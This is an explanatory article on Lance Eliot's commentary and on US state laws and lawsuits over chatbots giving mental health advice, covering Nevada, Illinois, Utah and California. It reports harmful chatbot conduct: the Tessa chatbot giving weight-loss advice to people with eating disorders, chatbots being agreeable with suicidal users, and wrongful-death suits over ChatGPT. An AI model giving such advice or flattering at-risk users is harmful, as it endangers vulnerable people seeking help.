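# Lance Eliot on laws and lawsuits over AI mental health advice

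## Lance Eliot and the rise of mental health advice from chatbots

Lance Eliot is a computer scientist, consultant and Forbes columnist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), law and mental health. Many people now describe their troubles to a chatbot, a program that converses in text or speech, and take its replies as advice. US states license therapists, but most of their licensing rules are older than software that can hold this kind of conversation. In 2025 Illinois and Nevada passed laws against AI therapy, and Utah set rules for mental health chatbots. Families of users who died by suicide have sued Character.AI and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

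### Eliot's career and writings

Eliot wrote about other uses of AI before he turned to mental health. His books include one on self-driving cars (2017), one on legal technology (2019) and *AI and Legal Reasoning Essentials* (2020). He was once a professor at the University of Southern California, where he headed an AI research laboratory. His biographies give no years for that post, but he had left it by August 2020.

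The biographies differ on his later posts, mostly because they date from different years. Eliot signed *Authorized and Unauthorized Practices of Law* (2020) as chief AI scientist at Techbrium, his consulting company, and as a fellow of CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal informatics (the use of computing in law). Global Legal Post's *Dr Lance Eliot*, which accompanies an article of February 2022, lists the same two posts. In March 2023 LawNext, a legal technology directory, listed him as Techbrium's founder and chief executive and still as a Stanford fellow. The National Law Review, in a profile with a 2025 copyright line, writes that he "recently served" at Stanford, so the fellowship had probably ended by then. Two undated profiles, New Law Journal's *Dr Lance Eliot* and Thinkers360's *Lance Eliot*, list the fellowship as current and are presumably older.

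Eliot was writing for Forbes by 2019, and his column there has had more than 8.1 million views, according to the National Law Review. He also hosts a podcast, *AI & Law* (2020), which had reached 100 episodes by 2026. Episodes by Eliot (2023) cover legal loopholes, lawyers who work across state lines, and proximate cause, which matters in the suicide lawsuits.

The sources for Eliot's views are his 2020 paper, his remarks to CBS News, the one-line notes to his podcast episodes, and other writers' summaries of two of his Forbes columns. They do not include the text of any of his Forbes columns, even those on the Nevada and Utah laws. None of them contains his position on the Illinois law or the suicide lawsuits.

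One of the two summaries, DB Recovery Resources' *Simulated therapists and patients*, is a single sentence about a column on AI personas that play therapist or patient for training and research. The other covers what AI companies may do with mental health conversations, which relates to consumer protection and is discussed below.

### The *60 Minutes* story

Eliot reached a television audience on 7 April 2024, when CBS broadcast a 60 Minutes report on chatbots as mental health support (60 Minutes, *Dr Kuznetzov, Your Chatbot Will See You Now, The Ring*, 2024). In the written version, CBS News' *Can AI help fill the therapist shortage?*, he explains how AI forms a reply. The system works out mathematically how words associate with each other, he said, and "it draws upon a vast array of data" to answer whatever the user types. This describes generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, which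 composes each reply anew, so nobody has written or read it beforehand.

The story contrasted generative AI with the older design of Woebot, a rule-based app launched in 2017 that could answer only with material from its own database. Staff psychologists, doctors and computer scientists maintained the database. Writers drafted the questions and answers and revised them in weekly sessions, and programmers coded them. The conversations drew on cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy in which patients learn to notice and challenge distorted thoughts. The app's maker, Woebot Health, reported 1.5 million users. By 2024, new users could get access only through an employer's benefit plan or a health professional.

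Closed chatbots could still be unreliable. Jon LaPook, the CBS medical correspondent, posed as a person with depression and told Woebot he would "jump that bridge" when he came to it, a deliberate twist on "cross that bridge". Woebot offered him specialised helplines when he combined the phrase with "I can't do anything about it now", but not when he typed the phrase alone. Monika Ostroff, a social worker who runs an eating disorders organisation, complained that rule-based chatbots give the same answer in the same words every time and people get bored of them.

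The contrast was sharper in 2024 than it is now. Woebot Health retired its app on 30 June 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The company had also begun to test the other design. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, by Campellone, Flom and colleagues, reports an exploratory randomised trial of a generative product. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, was a co-author.

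### Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot

CBS used a chatbot called Tessa to show what can go wrong when a closed system stops being closed. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, paid for the work. Tessa coached users through a course on body positivity, as Futurism reported, and was not meant for people in crisis. Every reply was prewritten because the team thought AI was not ready for these patients.

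In spring 2023 NEDA decided to close a telephone helpline that had run for more than 20 years, and it promoted Tessa as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot and asked how it supported people like her. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) reports that Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. According to CBS News, it also suggested a skinfold caliper, a tool for measuring body fat. Maxwell thought the advice was dangerous because most readers would take it for standard diet advice, but a focus on weight loss feeds an eating disorder. She sent NEDA screenshots, and NEDA took Tessa down within 24 hours, on 30 May 2023.

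Fitzsimmons-Craft told CBS that her "best estimation" was that Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added generative features to the program after her team handed it over. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, had already confirmed in 2023 that a systems upgrade the year before had added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. Rauws maintained that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would have refused.

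An earlier complaint fits this explanation less well. In October 2022 Ostroff had sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with fruit. Rauws said that this text was part of the prewritten script and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team wrote it. If Rauws was right, the rules did not keep bad advice out of Tessa, but only made it possible for someone to read and remove it before a patient saw it. Ostroff thought it did not matter whether the advice was scripted or generated, because the harm to the patient is the same.

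The dispute also shows that it can be hard to tell who is responsible for a chatbot's words. One group designed Tessa, a company operated and altered it, and a charity offered it to patients. Afterwards, they disagreed about who had written what and who had approved it.

### Kinds of chatbot, and how many people use them

Woebot and Tessa were both *purpose-built therapy chatbots*, meaning AI systems designed or marketed to support or treat mental health. Newer ones, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot, are generative from the start. *Generative AI Chatbot Delivers Great Results for Mental Health*, from Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine, describes Therabot's clinical trial as the first of a generative therapy chatbot. Its developers were still working on it in August 2026, when *Michael Heinz outlines vision for AI mental health care* (Hughes, 2026) profiled the Dartmouth psychiatrist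 involved.

A *general-purpose chatbot*, such as ChatGPT, is built for many uses, and people also ask it for mental health advice. A *companion chatbot* plays a character or friend in a continuing relationship with the user, as on Character.AI. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued that company over her son's death. She described its product as "conversational AI agents, or 'characters'", as quoted by Health Law Advisor.

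Under US drug and device law, whether a chatbot is regulated depends on what its maker claims. Slides on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website explain that a chatbot needs clearance if its maker claims it can "diagnose, treat or cure" a mental disorder. To get clearance, the maker has to demonstrate safety and efficacy. The presenters knew of no AI chatbot that had it. Chatbots for stress or emotional wellbeing are unregulated if their makers make no medical claims, and the presenters put Woebot in this group.

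Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, calls its AI tool a "coach". *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which clients have used in 352,649 conversations between therapy sessions. Its instructions forbid it to act as a therapist, diagnose or recommend medication. A second AI model checks each message for signs of danger. If it finds a serious one, the system pauses the conversation and shows a crisis line. It also alerts the client's therapist, whereas a general-purpose chatbot has no therapist to alert.

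Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation who led a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, told Fortune (2025) that it is ambiguous whether chatbots are "providing treatment or advice or companionship". A single conversation can move through all three without the user noticing.

Estimates of use are high but rough. About half of US adults use AI chatbots for some purpose, according to Pew Research Center figures in Psychiatric Times' *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026), and most psychologists report having patients who use them alongside or instead of therapy. Scult and colleagues cite evidence that almost half of people with mental health conditions have turned to AI chatbots for psychological support, but that includes anyone who has ever done so, not just regular users. According to Sentio's *AI and the Future of Therapy Careers*,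 a guide from a Californian training programme for therapists, tens of millions of Americans use general-purpose chatbots for this kind of support.

Cost, insurance, waiting lists and stigma explain much of the demand. Even after Tessa, Fitzsimmons-Craft told CBS that 80% of people with eating disorders and similar concerns never get help, and that technology was one solution among others.

### Rules set in advance

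Laws can restrict who may offer a risky service, and how, before anyone is harmed. For therapy, they do this mainly through licensing. Each state defines which activities count as practising a health profession and which licence they require, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Some rules also cover how people present themselves. In California, for example, only a licensed physician may advertise as someone who diagnoses or treats patients.

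Eliot's 2020 paper examines this problem as it applies to lawyers. Every US state bars people without a licence from practising law, but the states define the practice of law differently and often vaguely. According to Eliot, the profession focuses on who is giving legal advice instead of defining what it is. An AI system therefore may not give legal advice, however good, because it is not a lawyer. Eliot called this reasoning circular and doubted that it would last. He also described the older dispute over licensing. Defenders say licensing protects the public from incompetent advice and gives clients enforceable rights to loyalty and confidentiality, while critics say it protects lawyers' incomes and keeps out cheaper alternatives.

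He then asked which of a lawyer's obligations would attach to AI as it grew more autonomous. His grid sets nine factors against seven levels of automation, borrowing in part from the levels used for self-driving cars. The middle levels are where the answers change:

| Level of automation | Gives legal advice | Owes a duty of care | Open to malpractice claims | Faces legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
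| 2: advanced assistance | Maybe | No | No | Maybe |
| 3: semi-autonomous | Yes | No | No | Likely |
| 4: autonomous in one field of law | Yes | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| 5: fully autonomous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Level 3 is the awkward row because the software gives advice without a professional's duty of care to the client. Eliot called the grid a "strawman", a first version for others to correct, and he left open whether the AI itself or the people who built or deployed it would be responsible for its mistakes. The paper is about law, not therapy, and it predates ChatGPT, but a state that wants to use licensing to keep AI out of therapy or allow it in also has to decide what counts as the professional's work and who is responsible when software does it.

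Consumer protection law forbids any business to mislead its customers, whether or not the business needs a licence. In August 2025, for example, an investigation began into whether Meta and Character.AI had misled children with AI tools "disguised as therapy", as eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported.

Privacy is a related gap. HMP Global's *Policymakers And Lawmakers Eyeing New Regulations To Restrict Monetization* (2026) summarises Eliot's Forbes column of 3 February 2026, in which he argued that typical user agreements let AI companies reuse what people type, and that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, generally does not cover a casual mental health conversation with a general-purpose chatbot. A company can also infer that a user is anxious and sell that insight to advertisers without selling the conversation itself, and the user would probably never find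 out. Eliot described lawmakers' choice as one between "buyer beware" and new limits on this trade that would preserve the benefits of AI support.

### Lawsuits after harm

The other route starts when someone has been hurt. In a negligence claim, the injured person or their family must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. The breach must also be a *proximate* cause, meaning it is linked closely enough to the harm for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

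Product liability concerns what a company sold rather than how the company behaved. It makes a maker or seller responsible for harm from a defective product or a missing warning. One common test of a defect is what an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, relied on this test when they sued OpenAI. In a passage that PPC Land quotes, they alleged that the model behind ChatGPT "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect". The argument works only if a court accepts that a chatbot is a product. Defendants may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 US statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, though a chatbot's replies come from the company's own software.

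Such suits concern a past injury to one person, but plaintiffs can also ask for changes that affect everyone. A Connecticut estate that sued OpenAI in December 2025 wanted money and a court order for safeguards in ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). In another case, the family of a teenager who died of an overdose raised the licensing question in their lawsuit. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* lists their claims as defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and giving medical advice without a licence. OpenAI answered that the teenager had used an earlier version, since withdrawn, and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care".

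## Illinois and Nevada: laws against AI therapy

Nevada banned AI therapy before Illinois did, though many accounts call Illinois the first US state to do so. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 (AB 406) became law on 5 June 2025, and its bans took effect on 1 July. Illinois followed with House Bill 1806 (HB 1806), the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's official entry for the Act (2025) gives 1 August as the effective date, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) says the governor signed it on 4 August. These dates conflict, because the Act took effect "upon becoming law". It may be that 4 August was the date of the announcement.

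Both laws restrict companies that offer AI to the public and therapists who use it at work. The chatbots each law covers depend on its wording, which differs between the two states.

### Nevada's AB 406

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has two main rules for an "artificial intelligence provider", meaning anyone who operates or provides an AI system. One bars the provider from stating or implying that its system can provide professional mental health care, that users can get such care by talking to it, or that the system or any avatar in it is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. This rule also covers a chatbot's own statements, but only if the provider "knowingly" caused or programmed the chatbot to make them.

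The other rule bars providers from making available in Nevada any system "specifically programmed" to do something that would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. A disclaimer does not help, because the rule depends on what the company built, not how it describes the product.

Professional care means the kind of services that licensed providers typically offer to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illness or emotional and behavioural disorders. This definition is partly circular, because it defines therapy by what therapists do. In a 2020 paper, Eliot found a similar circularity in the rules on legal advice.

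The law exempts advertisements and statements about "materials, literature and other products" that offer self-help advice and do not purport to provide professional care. The maker of a stress app can therefore advertise it as self-help. But the exemption does not mention supplying the product itself, so an app that its maker programmed to deliver therapy would probably still be illegal, even if the maker advertised it as self-help.

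Companies that break these rules and people who call themselves therapists without a licence face a civil penalty of up to $15,000 per violation. The state's Division of Public and Behavioral Health can investigate and sue. It must also publish advice on how to find a licensed professional, where to get free or cheap help in a crisis, and how best to use AI when seeking care.

Under a separate section, therapists may not use AI in providing care directly to a patient. They may use it for *administrative support*, which in Nevada includes scheduling, billing, record-keeping and organising session notes. They must check the accuracy of any AI output used for billing or session notes and follow the privacy laws. A therapist who breaks these rules commits unprofessional conduct and may face discipline from the licensing board, but not the $15,000 penalty.

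Public schools, including charter schools, may not use AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. Quartz (2026) takes this to mean that staff cannot give a system a pupil's words and ask whether the pupil is in crisis. But the statute also requires the state Department of Education to write a policy on how staff may use AI while they counsel pupils, including a method for evaluating the tools' accuracy and effectiveness. Staff may then use AI as the policy allows, so a school counsellor could end up with more freedom to use it than a therapist in private practice.

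### Illinois's HB 1806

The central ban in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, the enacted form of HB 1806, prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" makes this broader than Nevada's definition, which concerns illnesses and disorders.

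Under the Act, licensed professionals include psychologists, social workers, counsellors, family therapists, psychiatric nurses and music therapists, but not physicians. Read literally, this would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, which legislators can hardly have intended. They probably meant the laws on medicine to govern doctors. Nevada's rules for therapists cover psychiatrists by name.

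An Illinois therapist may not let AI do any of the following:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any form of "therapeutic communication"
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states.

Therapeutic communication is a broad term that covers emotional support, reassurance or empathy offered to someone in distress in a clinical or professional setting. The enacted law allows AI to draft a treatment plan, but the therapist must approve it. This is looser than the rule the Illinois House Democrats (2025) described in a press release before the bill became law, when they said therapists could not use AI to make treatment plans.

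Therapists may otherwise use AI for two kinds of task, provided they take full responsibility for the results. *Administrative support* covers scheduling, billing, insurance claims and messages about logistics. *Supplementary support* is closer to the therapy itself and includes keeping client records and therapy notes, analysing anonymised data to track progress, and finding outside services for a client. The Act mistakenly says that administrative support must not involve "communication" of any kind, even though it lists appointment reminders as an example. Legislators presumably meant therapeutic communication, the phrase they used for supplementary support.

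A therapist who records or transcribes a session and wants to use AI for supplementary support, such as writing up the notes, must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose. The client must then agree in writing, on paper or electronically, and may withdraw consent later. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up does not count as consent. This excludes the sort of broad user agreement that Eliot described in his 2026 column on privacy, but it protects only therapists' clients, not people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot.

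The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A chatbot could hardly qualify under the first two, because peer support must come from people with "lived experience" of mental illness or of recovery from substance use, and religious counselling must come from clergy or other religious leaders.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Act. After a hearing, it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. Therapists can face the same penalty as companies.

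### Chatbots that never claim to be therapists

Neither law mentions ChatGPT or defines a general-purpose chatbot. AB 406 probably does not stop a company from offering one. A developer that builds a chatbot for many uses has not "specifically programmed" it for therapy, even if the chatbot sometimes responds to a distressed user much as a therapist would. A regulator could argue that training a chatbot specially for such conversations counts as specific programming. But the law would still apply only if the service amounted to professional practice, and advising a user to call a helpline would hardly qualify.

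Nevada's rule on claims leaves more room for argument, because a company can break it "implicitly". An advertisement in which a user recovers from depression by talking to a chatbot might break it, even without the word "therapist". If a chatbot calls itself a therapist only because a user asked it to play one, the company has probably not "knowingly" caused the claim. The question is harder if the operator of a companion chatbot learns that one of its characters claims to be a psychologist and leaves the character online, because the statute does not specify whether the operator has then knowingly caused the claim.

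HB 1806 is harder to apply. It has no equivalent of "specifically programmed", and a company can break it by providing therapy without advertising any. Whether it covers ChatGPT depends largely on the words "provided to" and "improve". If they refer to the company's purpose, ChatGPT is outside the law, since OpenAI offers it for almost any use. If they cover any conversation meant to make the user feel better, ChatGPT often provides therapy in Illinois without a licence.

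The second reading is far too broad, because it would require a licensed professional to lead a meditation class, which is also meant to improve mental health. A court would probably choose the narrower reading for this reason. OpenAI could also cite the exemption for self-help materials and educational resources, though a program that answers each user individually may not count as either.

The press has mostly assumed the narrow reading. A news story that ran in Fortune (2025) and in The Star as *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025) describes the Illinois and Nevada laws as bans on products that claim to provide mental health treatment. It adds that many of the state laws do not cover chatbots like ChatGPT, which aren't explicitly marketed for therapy. This is probably right about ChatGPT, but it understates both laws, because each can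 apply to a company that doesn't claim to provide treatment.

The gap matters because some of the deaths that lawmakers cite involved chatbots of this kind. An article on the Ohio House of Representatives website describes a Virginia bill modelled on the Illinois law. The bill's sponsor, Maldonado, pointed to recent suicides by teenagers who had used "nontherapeutic chatbots". A law like Illinois's might well not have covered those chatbots.

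### Arguments over the bans

Supporters base their case on the reason for licensing. Barbara Hernandez, an Illinois representative who backed HB 1806, compared therapy patients to someone with severe stomach pain who gets a diagnosis from a person or chatbot only pretending to be a doctor. She argued in the House Democrats' press release that those responsible would face serious consequences in any other field of medicine.

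The comparison works well against deceptive marketing but less well against a chatbot that openly tells users it is software. A state could also deal with deception by requiring disclosure, as Utah did. Supporters therefore need a further argument, that the advice itself is unsafe. Route Fifty's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* (2026) gives one version, that chatbots cannot offer true empathy or advice like a psychologist's, and that they are agreeable by design, which is dangerous for a user with suicidal thoughts. Disclosure does not solve these problems, but developers can make chatbots less agreeable, and agreeableness is at least as much a problem in the general-purpose chatbots that the bans probably miss.

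Critics of the bans worry about access to care. Pluribus News' *Can a chatbot be your therapist?* reports that advocates of chatbot therapy argue it can fill gaps left by a shortage of therapists. Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs the mental health chatbot Earkick, says in a story in The Star that millions of people use these tools and "they're not going back". She has a commercial interest in them, but the shortage is real. The counterargument to the critics is that access to bad advice doesn't count as access to care, and the chatbot Tessa's diet tips for people with eating disorders are a fair example. The bans also leave self-help products on the market. How much access people lose depends on what they do when a therapy app withdraws from their state. If they switch to ChatGPT, they may have fewer clinical safeguards.

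The laws also keep therapists from supervising AI that talks to their clients. In Illinois, for example, a therapist who let Grow Therapy's "coach" talk to clients and check their messages for danger could be letting AI communicate therapeutically and detect a mental state. Nevada's ban on AI in direct care could also apply. Grow might answer that coaching is not therapy, but a tool supervised by a therapist is at more legal risk than a general-purpose chatbot with no therapist involved.

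Supporters of the laws can reply that this kind of supervision is limited, since the therapist usually sees a message only after the client has read it. That is a reasonable worry about today's tools, but it does not explain why neither law exempts chatbots cleared by the FDA. A company could win that clearance and still be unable to offer its product in Nevada.

Regulators will often have to rely on complaints or advertisements to enforce these laws, because the conversations are private. Neither law gives injured users a right to sue under it, and a penalty of $10,000 or $15,000 is very little to a large AI company. The total could be higher, because both penalties apply per violation and neither law specifies whether violations are counted by product, user or conversation.

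By late September 2025, the makers of some apps had blocked users in states with bans, according to The Star, while others had changed nothing and were waiting for more legal clarity. The laws therefore had some effect within three months on companies that thought the bans applied to them, which were probably the makers of purpose-built therapy chatbots.

### Bans in other states

More states passed laws in 2026, though published counts differ. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) maps five states with therapy chatbot laws as of April: Idaho, Illinois, Nevada, Tennessee and Utah. In July, Quartz counted four states with a dedicated chatbot law. In November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

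Timing explains part of the difference, since Colorado's law dates from June. The categories also differ, because MultiState's map is not limited to bans. It includes Utah, which allows therapy chatbots under certain conditions. That may be why Idaho is on the map but not on Ruder's list.

Most of the new laws rely on the state's power to license therapists, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Maine's law, which took effect on 29 July, also treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice, so consumer protection law applies too.

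Colorado's law took effect on 12 August and, like the Illinois Act, limits therapists to administrative and supplementary uses of AI. It goes further on marketing: according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *6 states regulating AI in mental health*, companies may not market a chatbot as equivalent to a licensed therapist, and the chatbot may not imply that HIPAA or similar safeguards protect what users tell it. People who wrongly believe they have that protection could confide more than they otherwise would.

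### California's SB 903

California came close to passing a similar law. Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, introduced Senate Bill 903 in January 2026 with the same title as the Illinois Act. In a press release, he argued that AI can be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself". *SB 903* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, raised the concern that people were relying too much on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight.

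The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), reuses much of the Illinois wording but addresses several of the objections to it. It defines psychotherapy as services to "diagnose or treat" a disorder, dropping the word "improve", and it excludes general wellness guidance from therapeutic communication. AI could detect emotions or make therapeutic decisions if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. It could talk to patients without that approval if the FDA had cleared it for the purpose and it complied with HIPAA. Therapists whose employers required them to use a faulty tool would not face discipline for faults outside their control.

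SB 903 also barred anyone from advertising or purporting to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot, or claiming that the chatbot was a therapist. The rule banned only these claims, so a companion chatbot that offered comfort and called itself a friend would not have broken it.

The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, as LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Both votes were well above the two-thirds each house needs to override a veto, but overrides are rare.

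Newsom thought the restrictions too broad, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He objected, among other things, to requiring a professional to approve routine screening decisions. Under the bill, AI could give a patient a standard questionnaire and add up the score, but a licensed professional had to approve any judgement about how urgently the patient needed therapy. He invited legislators to try again with a narrower bill that still protected professional judgement.

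He did sign Assembly Bill 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed health professionals. It also extends California's medical confidentiality law to health care chatbots. An earlier California law widened the ban on impersonating a health professional to include AI.

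## Utah: rules for mental health chatbots instead of a ban

Utah regulated AI therapy before Nevada and Illinois did, but did not ban it. Governor Spencer Cox signed House Bill 452 on 25 March 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Utah Enacts Mental Health Chatbot Law* (2025), and the law took effect on 7 May. It lets companies offer mental health chatbots to people in Utah if they follow rules on disclosure, user data and advertising. Companies that also take certain safety measures gain some protection from the state's licensing laws.

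The law grew partly out of an agreement between the state and ElizaChat, a company with a mental health app. According to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI*, ElizaChat had to refer severe cases to trusted adults. In return, it got 30 days to fix the problem if its app provided mental health therapy, which requires a licence in Utah. HB 452 offers every company a similar arrangement.

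### What HB 452 covers and requires

The final text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) sets two conditions for a product to count as a mental health chatbot. First, it must use generative AI to hold conversations similar to the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. Second, either its supplier must represent that it can provide therapy or help users manage or treat mental health conditions, or "a reasonable person would believe" that it can, even if the supplier makes no such claim.

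The law excludes AI that only provides scripted output, such as guided meditations, even if someone wrote bad advice into the script. Woebot's rule-based app would have been exempt, as would the eating disorder chatbot Tessa before its operator added generative AI. The law also excludes AI that only analyses what people write in order to connect them with a human therapist.

A chatbot that the law covers must clearly tell users that it is AI and not a human:

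- before they can use its features
- at the start of a conversation, if they have not used it in the past seven days
- whenever they ask whether they are dealing with AI.

Someone who uses the chatbot every day might see the notice only once. New York's 2025 law on AI companions is stricter. According to Aldhalimi's *Governing AI for Mental Health* (2026), it requires a notice at the start of a conversation, at most once a day, and another every three hours if the conversation continues.

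Suppliers in Utah may not sell users' messages or identifiable health information, or share them with third parties. The law defines health information broadly enough to include a company's inference that a user is anxious. Eliot warned in his 2026 column on privacy that companies could sell such inferences. A supplier may still send health information to a user's doctor or health plan if the user agrees. It may also send it to a contractor that helps run the chatbot if both companies follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules. These exceptions mention only health information. Read literally, they would let a start-up whose chatbot runs on another company's model send that company a message about depression but not one about the weather, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

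The chatbot may advertise a product during a conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The supplier may not use people's messages to tailor advertisements or choose which products to advertise to them, except to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. The chatbot may recommend a particular licensed therapist.

Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces these rules and can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation, compared with maximums of $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada. It can also take the supplier to court, where a judge may order the supplier to stop the violations and give up the money it made from them. Some of that money can go to injured customers. Users cannot sue under HB 452 themselves.

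### The affirmative defence

None of these rules concerns the quality of a chatbot's advice. HB 452 deals with that through an *affirmative defence*, meaning facts that a defendant can prove to escape liability even if the accusation is true. To use it, a supplier must:

1. write a policy on the chatbot's purpose, limits and safety procedures, and put it into practice
2. keep records of the underlying AI models, the training data, the handling of user data, and its work on accuracy and safety
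3. file the policy with the state and pay a fee
4. show that it was following the whole policy at the time of the alleged violation.

The policy has to describe 15 procedures. For example, the supplier must involve licensed therapists in development and review, give users a way to report harmful conversations, and respond in real time to an acute risk of physical harm. It must also put users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit.

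The most demanding procedure is testing, which the supplier must do before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that the chatbot's output poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed human. HB 452 sets no method for this comparison, and researchers have not agreed on one. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026), a summary of a workshop with clinicians, developers and patient advocates, explains that the most dangerous conversations are rare and hard to simulate. Tests of a single session also reveal little about long-term effects.

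HB 452 does not require the state to approve the policy. A weak policy might be discovered only after something has gone wrong, when the supplier is defending a case and has to prove that the policy met the requirements.

In return, the supplier gets a fairly narrow defence. It applies only to actions under two subsections of Utah's licensing code, which cover unlawful and unprofessional conduct, such as practising without a licence. It does not excuse a supplier that sells users' data or hides that its chatbot is AI. The supplier's policy must also cover compliance with those rules, so a supplier that breaks them could lose the defence too. The defence also does not protect a company from a negligence or product liability suit by a user's family.

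### Criticism of the voluntary approach

Aldhalimi objects that the defence makes the law's safety measures voluntary, since a supplier that does not want the defence can ignore them. A supplier that does want it could still do little, because HB 452 does not define what counts as involving therapists, and minimal advice from one might meet the requirement. *Responsible AI in mental healthcare* (Schoene, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight by licensed professionals among the law's mandates, but it is only a condition of the defence.

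Utah's defenders reply that the rules have to adapt because the technology changes faster than legislatures can act. Huntsman Mental Health Institute's *Utah Charts a New Path for Regulating Mental Health AI* summarises a commentary by Nina de Lacy, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, and Zachary Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office. They argue that strict limits could push people towards riskier general-purpose chatbots. "Adaptive regulation is not a euphemism for weak regulation," de Lacy said. The state's review found that clinicians tended to stress the harms, while people who had lived with mental illness often stressed access and independence. Boyd has a stake in the argument, since that review helped shape the law.

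This is a good reason not to write detailed technical tests into a statute, but it does not explain why a company may operate without a crisis procedure. A state can require a procedure and let the company design it. New York, for instance, requires operators of AI companions to refer users to care when they detect suicidal thoughts.

A company's incentive to file a policy also depends on how much it fears a licensing case. The maker of a purpose-built therapy chatbot has good reason to file, but a company that denies offering therapy has much less reason, even if millions of people use its chatbot for therapy.

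Utah's decision not to ban chatbots has support elsewhere. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Pluribus News (*Legislators move to rein in AI therapy*) that "we don't support an all-out ban", but wants consumers to understand the tools' limits. Palmer and Schwan (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots*, argue that regulators must accept that people already treat themselves with these tools. They also favour a voluntary scheme in which non-prescription products could earn a certificate of safety and efficacy, but they would add independent audits, whereas HB 452 lets a supplier review its own chatbot.

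### One chatbot under three laws

Suppose a user tells a general-purpose chatbot that panic attacks keep them off the bus. The chatbot talks them through slow breathing, explains that the attacks pass, and plans a series of short rides, much as a therapist might. This could happen with nobody claiming that the chatbot is a therapist, or with the company advertising it as an "AI therapist for panic". No human therapist is involved in either case, so only the company could be liable.

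| State | No claim to be a therapist | Company advertises an "AI therapist" |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Unclear whether HB 452 applies. If it does, the company is liable only for breaking the rules on disclosure, data or advertising (up to $2,500 per violation) | HB 452 applies. The company also risks a licensing case, in which it could use the affirmative defence if it qualifies |
| Nevada | Probably not liable | Liable for the claim (up to $15,000 per violation) |
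| Illinois | Liable only if the coaching counts as therapy (up to $10,000 per violation) | Probably liable for offering therapy without a licensed professional (up to $10,000 per violation) |

It is unclear whether Utah's HB 452 applies, because that depends on what a reasonable person would believe the chatbot can do. A reasonable person might well expect a chatbot to help with panic, because so many people use chatbots for emotional support. But a court could consider the product as a whole instead of this conversation, and it might not treat occasional panic attacks as a "mental health condition". If HB 452 does apply, the coaching itself does not violate it, but the company would violate it if, for example, it used the conversation to choose advertisements for anxiety remedies.

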